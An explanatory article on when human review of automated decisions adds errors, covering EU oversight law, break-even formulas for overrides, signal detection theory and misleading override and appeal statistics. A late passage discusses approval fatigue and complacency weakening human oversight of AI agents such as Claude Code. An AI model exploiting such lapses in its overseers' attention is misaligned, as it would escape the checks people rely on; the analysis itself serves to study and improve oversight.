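# When human review of automated decisions adds error: rewards for intervening and wrong overrides

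## Human review of automated decisions and its two kinds of mistake

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided or proposed and can change it. Courts, hospitals, police forces, welfare agencies, lenders and employers all use some version of it. The usual justification is that automated systems make mistakes and a person will catch some of them. But the reviewer can also change a correct decision, which introduces a new error.

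A radiologist checking a head CT scan for acute bleeding is a good example, one that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use to illustrate a framework for human oversight. An AI tool analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist looks at the flags and the images and makes a quick decision about treatment. The tool's output before anyone has reviewed it is the *recommendation*, and the radiologist is the *reviewer*. Replacing the tool's finding with a different one is an *override*. ("Intervention" is the wider word, which also covers stopping a system or editing its output.)

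Suppose the tool reports no bleeding. The report is either right or wrong, and the radiologist either accepts or rejects it. These four outcomes also arise in a bail hearing or a loan application.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Right decision stands | Wrong override |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Missed error | Error caught |

A reviewer makes a missed error by accepting a wrong decision from the tool, and a wrong override by rejecting a correct one. Overriding is not the cautious choice by default, because a wrong override can cause either a missed bleed or a false alarm. A radiologist who dismisses a real bleed that the tool flagged may leave the patient untreated, and one who sees a bleed in a scan that the tool correctly cleared may put the patient through an unnecessary procedure.

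A wrong override leaves the patient worse off than the tool alone would have, whereas a missed error leaves the outcome unchanged. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and what share of its right answers the reviewer wrongly overrides. Missed errors still matter a great deal. A hospital may have bought the tool only because it expected a radiologist to catch them.

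Sorting cases into these four boxes requires a standard for the right decision, and some fields have no agreed standard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring example. The provider of a system that selects candidates for interview promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the shortlist fails the provider's test. A reviewer might still judge it fair, since one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. Whether overriding the shortlist is a correction or a new error depends on whether the standard is the provider's threshold or the reviewer's reading of discrimination law. Laux and Ruschemeier add that only another court proceeding can test the outcome of a court proceeding.

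### Review before a decision, review afterwards, and appeal

The radiologist sees the tool's output before anyone acts on it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, focuses on this real-time review because a person can still step in before the output does harm. Lawyers often call such a reviewer a "human in the loop", which *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines as someone involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. This reviewer sees the usual mix of cases. If the system is any good, most of its recommendations are right, and overriding those would be a mistake.

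Some reviews take place after a decision has taken effect. A senior radiologist might audit past diagnoses, or a safety officer might watch for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. These checks come too late for the patients involved, but they can reveal problems that no single case shows, such as unequal treatment of different groups. They can also lead people to retrain or redesign the system, or to change the work around it. Gaube and colleagues call monitoring that leads to such changes "systemic oversight".

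In an appeal, the person affected asks a human to review a decision the system has made, such as refusing a benefit or a loan. The refusal counts as the system's recommendation here, even though it has already taken effect. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is sceptical of this safeguard because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the means to appeal or don't know that they can, and the remedy may be slow.

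Appeals also give reviewers an unrepresentative selection of cases. People seldom contest a mistake in their own favour, so appeals rarely correct those errors, and the refusals people do contest may well be wrong more often than the average refusal. An override rate on appeal therefore can't be interpreted in the same way as one from routine checking.

### Overreliance and algorithm aversion

Overreliance is accepting recommendations that the reviewer's own judgement would have improved. The tendency behind it is *automation bias*, which psychologists documented in aviation long before current AI systems existed. It can lead to an omission error, in which the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible bleed that the tool didn't flag. It can also lead to a commission error, in which the reviewer follows the system's advice despite evidence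 against it.

The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too. This is good evidence of automation bias because the experimenters knew which suggestions were wrong. The EDPS also treats police in Durham, England, as a classic case of automation bias because officers often followed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Frequent agreement alone is much weaker evidence, since officers would also have agreed often if the tool had usually been right.

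Reviewers may miss a system's error through inattention, but they may also spot it and let it stand. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be correct, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on specialised data.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier define it as trusting an algorithm's opinion less than a human's even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. It naturally leads reviewers to make wrong overrides.

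Human reviewers tend to make two kinds of mistake: accepting wrong recommendations and overriding correct ones. Green reports that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, frequently override recommendations to release defendants. These examples come from different groups, but Green reads the experimental literature as showing that people in general both rely on inaccurate advice and discount accurate advice. A reviewer who is bad at telling right recommendations from wrong ones will accept some wrong ones and override some correct ones. Making that reviewer more suspicious changes the mix of mistakes without improving the reviewer's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. How the two tendencies interact in one person is still unclear, and Laux and Ruschemeier leave open whether they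 might cancel out.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

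A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if it has a nominal human reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, the test is whether the automated result was decisive for the final loan decision, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it.

The EU's AI Act goes further into the reviewer's working conditions, though only for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets reviewers do several things:

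- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system altogether

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and it does not mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation for this choice in the Act's drafting history. The duty to help reviewers understand a system's capacities could partly address algorithm aversion, since a reviewer who knows how well a tool performs has less reason to distrust it. But the Act explicitly warns only against relying too much on a system, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this may encourage providers to design for too many corrections rather than too few.

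Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, also guards more against wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The second person can catch a false match that the first accepted, but Article 14 has no equivalent check on a reviewer who rejects a true one. Treating a false match as the worse mistake may be sensible where it could lead to an arrest.

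These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its recitals attribute the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it includes Article 14, which is in section 2.

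### Can reviewers do what the rules assume?

Green thinks that rules of this kind assume people can oversee algorithms, and that policymakers have not tested this assumption. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, and fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

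He finds problems with each approach. An agency can get round a ban on *solely* automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Reviewers with discretion can correct errors, but the evidence he collects suggests that they usually make decisions worse when they depart from the algorithm's advice. Under the documents that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings already have the power to disagree. Explanations of a system's output have not reliably helped people use it, and have sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

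Green also takes up the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that organisations adopt a system because it performs better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its work. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

This is a serious objection, but it has less force where the reviewer knows something that the system doesn't. A radiologist, for example, may know that the patient fell down the stairs an hour ago. Green answers that people struggle to combine such knowledge with algorithmic advice because they give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. He acknowledges evidence on the other side, including an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He also treats how good oversight can be as an open empirical question. One promising idea is to have reviewers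 record a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion. His evidence therefore supports not assuming that review works much more strongly than it supports concluding that review can't work.

Green also objects that, however good the reviewers are, a requirement for human oversight can make a poor system look safe enough to adopt, and it puts a low-ranking employee in position to take the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies, before adopting a system, to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works and then submit that evidence to public review. He says agencies should improve or stop using any system that needs a great many overrides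 to be trustworthy.

Human reviewers can serve purposes besides accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list several, including protecting people's dignity, providing accountability and slowing a process that might otherwise move too fast. A reviewer could do some good in these ways without catching a single error. But a wrong override is still wrong when it serves one of these purposes, and the person subject to the decision still bears the consequences.

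Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve it. In *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the reviewer intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts the system when it works well, to the point where the two together outperform either alone. They explicitly include "risks introduced by human intervention" among the things oversight should reduce only when they describe synergy. An organisation that aims only for error detection could easily keep a careful count of the errors its reviewers catch and never look for wrong overrides.

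By the synergy standard, a radiologist who leaves a correct recommendation alone does the job as well as one who corrects a mistake, but the hospital's records may not show this. The hospital can see immediately that a radiologist changed the tool's finding, but it may need further scans, a second expert or months of waiting to learn whether the change was right. This delay may matter when radiologists are rewarded for intervening.

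## When an override lowers the error rate and when it raises it

Three rates, combined in one formula, determine whether a radiologist's overrides reduce errors. They are the tool's *error rate before review* (e), the *catch rate* (h), which is the share of wrong recommendations the radiologist overrides, and the *wrong-override rate* (f), which is the share of correct recommendations the radiologist overrides.

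If there are only two possible answers, such as bleeding or no bleeding, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. The errors left after review are then the wrong recommendations that the radiologist accepted, which make up e(1 − h) of all cases, and the right ones that the radiologist overturned, which make up (1 − e)f:

error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if this total is smaller than e, which happens when eh is larger than (1 − e)f. The radiologist has to correct more cases than they spoil. Rearranged, the condition is:

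h/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of right recommendations for every wrong one, and it climbs steeply as the system gets better.

| Error rate before review | Ratio of h to f needed to break even | Wrong-override rate above which review can't help |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |

The last column follows because a reviewer can't catch more than 100% of the system's mistakes. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who overturns 2% of its right answers will add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every mistake.

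In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition for large language models that revise an earlier answer. The derivation only counts right and wrong answers before and after revision, so it applies equally to human reviewers. Reitich also shows how little an organisation can learn from totals alone. In one published test, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 school maths problems right before it revised its answers and 183 right afterwards. It may have corrected none of its nine mistakes and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made seventeen right answers wrong. Only a record of each answer before and after revision could show which happened.

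### One reviewer, two systems

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of right ones. The reviewer checks 10,000 recommendations from a poor system and 10,000 from a good one.

| | System wrong 30% of the time | System wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 3,000 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 1,800 | 300 |
| Missed errors | 1,200 | 200 |
| Wrong overrides | 350 | 475 |
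| Error rate after review | 15.5% | 6.75% |

With the poor system, review cuts the error rate by almost half. With the good one, it raises the error rate from 5% to 6.75%. The reviewer is equally skilled and suspicious in both cases, but the good system leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn. This reviewer lowers the error rate only when the system's own error rate is above about 7.7%, or f/(f + h).

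An organisation could easily fail to notice that review now adds errors. If it replaces the poor system with the good one and keeps the reviewer, its final error rate falls from 15.5% to 6.75%, which looks like a success. It would have to compare the final decisions with the new system's recommendations to find the problem.

*Override precision*, the share of overrides that replaced a wrong recommendation, falls from 84% to 39%. When there are two options and both kinds of mistake matter equally, review lowers the error rate only if precision is above 50%. The override rate alone doesn't show whether review lowers the error rate, because reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects.

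Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, observed something close to this reversal. They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

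In the first ten cases, each physician saw one wrong recommendation. The physicians were right 81% of the time, so they did worse than the system alone. Even if they all accepted the wrong recommendation, they must have overturned at least 9.5% of the right ones to make that many errors. In the later blocks they did better than the system, but worse than physicians who judged the sounds before seeing any advice. When all the advice was wrong, they still gave the right answer 58% of the time.

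The experiment changed more than the system's accuracy, because the blocks always came in the same order and, in the last one, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording. Still, the physicians' input lowered accuracy when the system was good and raised it when the system was bad. Half of the physicians had to record their own judgement before seeing the advice, the arrangement that Green thought promising. This didn't improve accuracy overall, and in the last block that group was 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the other group.

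*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar loss in lie detection. People who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves. Those who saw a much weaker model's predictions were 57% accurate, which was not significantly better than that model. A weaker model leaves more errors for a reviewer to correct, but the reviewer may not be able to correct them.

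### When there are more than two answers

A reviewer who rejects a diagnosis still has to choose another, and may choose wrongly. Let r be the probability that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. Only e·h·r of all cases then change from wrong to right, and review lowers the error rate only if:

e·h·r > (1 − e)f

If the reviewer above finds the right replacement only half the time (r = 0.5), the poor system's error rate after review is 24.5% instead of 15.5%, and the good system's rises to 8.25%. The crossover moves from an error rate of 7.7% to about 14%, so the reviewer does harm with some systems that they would have improved if there had been only two options. Precision also has to be higher, because two overrides in three must replace a wrong recommendation to leave the error rate unchanged.

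Wrong replacements are common when language models review their own work. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, includes a test in which models revised their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. Among the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the model repeated its original answer 56% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 28% of the time. Human reviewers may have quite different figures, but an audit that counts every override of a wrong recommendation as a success would still count wrong replacements as successes. Reitich's correction rate avoids this by counting only answers that end up right, so it equals h times r.

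### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far a missed error and a wrong override have counted the same, but one may do much more harm. Let M be the cost of a missed error and K the cost of a wrong override, each compared with making the right decision. If the reviewer thinks that a recommendation has probability p of being wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of pM and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)K. Overriding is cheaper when:

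p > K/(K + M)

This gives the best *intervention threshold*, the probability of error at which a reviewer should start to override. The threshold is 50% if a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad, and 10% if a missed error is nine times as bad.

A reviewer who follows the 10% rule will override many right recommendations. In cases exactly at the threshold, nine in ten recommendations are right. In the other cases the reviewer overrides, the recommendation is more likely to be wrong, so more than 10% of all overrides will be correct. That share may still be well below half, even though the overrides are worth making.

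At these costs, the reviewer who raised the good system's error rate made 475 wrong overrides costing 475K and caught 300 errors, saving 2,700K. Review therefore prevented far more harm than it caused, even though it added mistakes. It would stop being worthwhile only if a missed error cost less than about 1.6 times as much as a wrong override. An organisation therefore can't conclude from a precision of 39% that its reviewers override too often. It needs to decide what each kind of mistake costs, preferably before it looks at their record.

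The harm from a missed error or a wrong override can also depend on what the system recommended. Suppose that leaving a real bleed untreated is nine times as bad as an unnecessary procedure. If the tool reports no bleeding, missing its error leaves a bleed untreated, so the radiologist should override once the chance that the tool is wrong reaches 10%. If the tool reports a bleed, a wrong override leaves the bleed untreated, so the threshold is 90%. Rewarding the radiologist for overrides regardless of what the tool reported would encourage helpful overrides on some scans and harmful ones on others.

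### Sensitivity and threshold

Two reviewers may catch the same share of errors for different reasons. One can't tell the wrong recommendations from the right ones, while the other suspects the wrong ones but rarely acts. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two cases. Psychologists use it to study how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is ambiguous, as when an operator looks for a fault in noisy readings.

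A human reviewer tries to detect wrong recommendations. Suppose that the radiologist examines each scan and forms a score for how suspicious the recommendation seems. Wrong recommendations tend to get higher scores than right ones, but the scores overlap because some right recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look plausible. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two sets of scores are. The standard measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the radiologist can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

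The radiologist also needs a cut-off score above which they override the recommendation. Lowering the cut-off catches more errors but also overturns more correct recommendations, because the scores for wrong and correct recommendations overlap as much as before. Only greater sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, can raise the catch rate without raising the wrong-override rate.

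In the simplest version of the theory, both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a wrong-override rate of 5% then has a d′ of about 1.9. The same reviewer could use other cut-offs without becoming any better or worse at spotting errors:

| Cut-off | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error rate after review, from 30% | Error rate after review, from 5% |
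|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 1.6% | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 15.5% | 6.75% |
| Low | 80% | 14.5% | 16.2% | 14.8% |

With the good system, the reviewer raises the error rate at the middle cut-off and lowers it somewhat at the high one. The reviewer in the earlier example went wrong by keeping a cut-off that suited a worse system. But even the best possible cut-off would only let this reviewer reduce a 5% error rate to about 4.2%, while catching about a quarter of the errors. A hospital that wanted a much larger reduction would have to improve the reviewer's sensitivity or the tool itself.

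Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best cut-off. If the event to detect is a wrong recommendation, the reviewer should override when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong recommendation than from a right one:

(1 − e)/e × K/M

When the two costs are equal, this is the same as the break-even ratio, which is 2.3 for a system that is wrong 30% of the time and 19 for one that is wrong 5% of the time. It is also another form of the cost rule, because the probability that a recommendation is wrong depends on both how suspicious the case looks and how often the system errs. An odd-looking scan is therefore a weaker reason to override a tool that is nearly always right.

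*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that operators who receive an automated diagnosis shift their cut-off in the right direction, but by less than they should. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. Based on the arithmetic, overriding should do the most damage in these cases.

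#### The theory applied to oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight can be effective only if people reliably detect errors, and propose using signal detection theory to study what affects error detection. They distinguish sensitivity from "response bias", a person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

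If reviewers miss errors because they can't reliably tell wrong decisions from right ones, telling them to intervene more will mostly produce wrong overrides. They may need better information, more time or more training. If they recognise errors but let them stand, lowering their threshold for intervening is the right remedy. Gaube and colleagues, who build on this work, ask whether reviewers have the relevant clues, notice them and interpret them correctly. They add that the perceived consequences of errors and interventions influence this interpretation, so a reviewer's threshold depends partly on what they expect to follow from each kind of mistake.

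*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how people's decision threshold can change without a significant change in their accuracy. In the study, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, which changed the mix of their mistakes. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was no different.

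Benk and Miller measured the threshold for finding a theme, not the threshold for overriding advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a "hit" as accepting correct advice, and its rates cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Someone who rejects half of the correct advice in those cases may still have a low wrong-override rate overall, because f is calculated over all correct recommendations, including those the person agreed with from the start. Published hit rates therefore need converting before they can be used in the error formula.

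### Known truth, independent cases and stable reviewers

The calculations above assume that someone can establish the right answer. Reitich points out that there needn't be a single right answer, as long as the same rule decides success before and after review. The theory is harder to apply to unfairness. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, but say that doing so requires choosing a standard of fairness, as the hiring example in the previous section illustrated. There has also been little measurement so far. Jakob (2026) describes an analysis of how people detect gender discrimination as a first step beyond using the theory only as a concept.

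Even where everyone agrees on the standard, the answer key may contain mistakes, and the key has to be more accurate as the system improves. Suppose that a system is wrong 1% of the time and that the auditors' key is independently wrong 2% of the time. In a two-option decision, about two thirds of the disagreements between the system and the key would be mistakes in the key. A reviewer who sided with the auditors in those cases would get credit for catching errors while overriding correct decisions.

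The formula also treats each case separately, but a fault can cause a long run of errors. In the heart-sound experiment, every recommendation in the last block was wrong. A physician who realised this could have reversed all ten and scored 100%. Only 12.5% of the physicians later said, without prompting, that they had noticed the system getting worse. An override that reveals a fault can also prevent many later errors if it leads someone to repair or stop the system.

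Average rates are unreliable when the mix of cases changes. In Reitich's tests on arithmetic problems of varying complexity, rates averaged over all the problems could give poor predictions for a sample with a different mix. Separate rates for each level of complexity predicted better on average. Similarly, if a hospital starts to receive more difficult scans, the previous year's catch rate could be a poor predictor.

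The assumption of a stable reviewer is probably the weakest. The example of the two systems kept the reviewer's catch rate at 60%, but the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They showed 801 untrained people pairs of photographs that commercial algorithms had matched, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. At a lenient setting, which would falsely match between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, the reviewers missed 8.5% of the false matches. At a strict setting, where that rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they missed 21%. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell true matches from false ones, fell from 1.81 to 1.24.

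Stricter settings therefore left fewer false matches, but those that remained also looked more alike to people. Review is less useful at stricter settings because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. The share of false matches that people missed also varied almost twofold across four algorithms of comparable accuracy.

The reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches, which would mean a wrong-override rate of 33%. The rate would almost certainly be lower in ordinary use. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most difficult pairs, three quarters of each person's pairs were of different people, and "I am not sure" counted as rejecting the match. The reviewers also didn't know what the algorithm had decided. In real work they often would, and they might then reject fewer true matches and miss more false ones.

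A reviewer's performance can change during a single shift. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* compares the first and last four minutes of an online monitoring task, in experiments with 102 and 192 people, and reports changes in how much people leaned towards one answer, how often their attention lapsed and how often they guessed. A bonus for intervening could also shift the threshold. Reitich warns against treating correction rates as fixed properties of a language model, and the same applies to people. Both h and f depend on the reviewer, the system, the cases and the working conditions, so a hospital that changes any of these has to measure h and f again.

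## Necessary high override rates and uninformative ones

If radiologists override 20% of a tool's recommendations, they may be correcting frequent mistakes, or they may be overturning recommendations more or less at random.

### Three kinds of overriding

Comparing the catch rate (h) with the wrong-override rate (f) separates three cases:

- Overrides are *uninformative* if h = f. The reviewer is as likely to overturn a right recommendation as a wrong one, so an override is no evidence of a mistake.
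- Overrides are *informative but harmful* if h is higher than f, but h/f is below the break-even ratio of (1 − e)/e. The reviewer can spot errors to some extent but spoils more decisions than they correct.
- Overrides are *informative and useful* if h/f is above the break-even ratio.

Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time, which makes the break-even ratio 4. Three reviewers, Asha, Chloe and Ben, each check 1,000 of its recommendations and override 200.

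| | Asha | Chloe | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong-override rate | 2.5% | 15% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 180 | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong overrides | 20 | 120 | 160 |
| Missed errors | 20 | 120 | 160 |
| Override precision | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate after review | 4% | 24% | 32% |

Asha's overrides are useful, Chloe's are informative but harmful, and Ben's are uninformative. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the three apart. If R is the override rate and P is override precision, then with two possible answers:

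error rate after review = e + R(1 − 2P)

Precision determines whether review helps, and the override rate determines by how much. Ben picks cases without regard to whether the system is wrong, so his precision is 20%, the same as the system's error rate, e. Overrides are therefore uninformative when precision equals e, and informative but harmful when precision is between e and the 50% break-even point.

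This ordering holds only for systems that are right more often than wrong. If a system is wrong 60% of the time, overriding a random 20% of its recommendations lowers the error rate to 56%, but reversing all of them would lower it to 40% without any human review.

### When a system needs many overrides

A high override rate is *necessary* if the system's errors, or the harm from missing them, require it. Each override can fix at most one error, so the error rate after review can't be lower than e − R, the system's error rate minus the override rate. To cut a 20% error rate to 5%, reviewers have to override at least 15% of recommendations, even if they never make a mistake. Capping overrides at 10% would leave at least 10% of decisions wrong.

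When missed errors do much more harm than wrong overrides, a reviewer may need to override often even if the system is usually right. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors but also overturns 14.5% of its right recommendations. The reviewer then overrides about 18% of all cases, and fewer than a quarter of those overrides are correct. But if a missed error does twenty times as much harm as a wrong override, this review still cuts the total harm from mistakes by about two thirds.

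Even when a system needs many overrides, its reviewer may override the wrong recommendations. Ben's system gets 200 recommendations wrong and he overrides 200, but 160 of his overrides are mistakes.

Overrides of a badly calibrated system, one whose stated probabilities don't match how often things happen, are harder to classify. In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends treatment whenever it puts a patient's risk at 50% or more. Of 1,000 patients, 300 get a score between 50% and 70%, but only 60 of them need treatment. The tool is wrong about the other 240 and makes another 35 errors among the remaining 700 patients. A reviewer who knows that scores in this range are too high rejects treatment for all 300. The error rate falls from 27.5% to 9.5%, with an override rate of 30% and a precision of 80%.

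These overrides are useful, but the reviewer can't tell which of the 300 patients need treatment. Within that group, h and f are both 100%. The reviewer only knows which group the tool misjudges, and the hospital could get the same result by raising the tool's treatment cut-off to 70%. The high override rate is necessary only until someone repairs the tool. Checking h and f within groups of similar cases would show whether the reviewer adds anything that a simple correction to the tool couldn't.

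### A low override rate is just as ambiguous

Suppose two hospitals each check 10,000 recommendations and override 100, 90 of them correctly. The first hospital's tool is wrong 1% of the time, so its reviewers catch 90 of 100 errors and make 10 new ones, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. The second hospital's tool is wrong 20% of the time, so its reviewers catch 90 of 2,000 errors and make 10 new ones, which leaves 1,920 wrong decisions.

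The two hospitals have the same override rate and override precision, so an auditor who examined every override but no acceptances would give both the same excellent rating.

A similar ambiguity affects one of the few override figures that a developer has published for a software agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks users by default before it runs commands or changes files, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93% of these requests. If 7% of the proposed actions were wrong, users could have refused exactly those, but if 20% were wrong, they approved at least 13 bad actions in every 100 requests.

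Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also links this fatigue to repeated requests, and lists automation bias among the other obstacles to oversight. Unchecked approval is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the 93%, but the figure doesn't show how large a part.

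The figure also leaves out work where users have switched off the requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Experienced users may be trusting the agent too much, or they may have found that watching the work and stepping in occasionally is better than approving each action.

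Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. So when an agent improves, the override rate may fall both because there is less to correct and because people have stopped checking its decisions.

### Appeals cover only contested cases

American health insurers overturn most of the refusals that patients appeal under Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the public Medicare scheme. These insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a service before the patient receives it. Staff make many of these decisions, with or without software, but appeals select cases in the same way whether or not the refusal was automated.

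Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a health policy organisation's analysis of official data. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

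The 80.7% overturn rate applies only to the 11.5% of refusals that were appealed, so insurers overturned about 9.3% of all refusals. Because nobody appealed the other 88.5%, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%, even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly.

Comparisons between services can mislead in the same way. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures from reports by the US health department's inspector general for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

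| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeed far more often than other appeals, but the share of all refusals that insurers reverse differs much less. Patients refused a nursing facility may have contested only the most obvious mistakes, or insurers may have conceded more easily.

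HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) treats the 95% figure as evidence that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care, and raises concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed. That inference is reasonable, but a reversal doesn't always prove an error. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the required documents. Both the refusal and the reversal could then be right, given what the insurer had each time.

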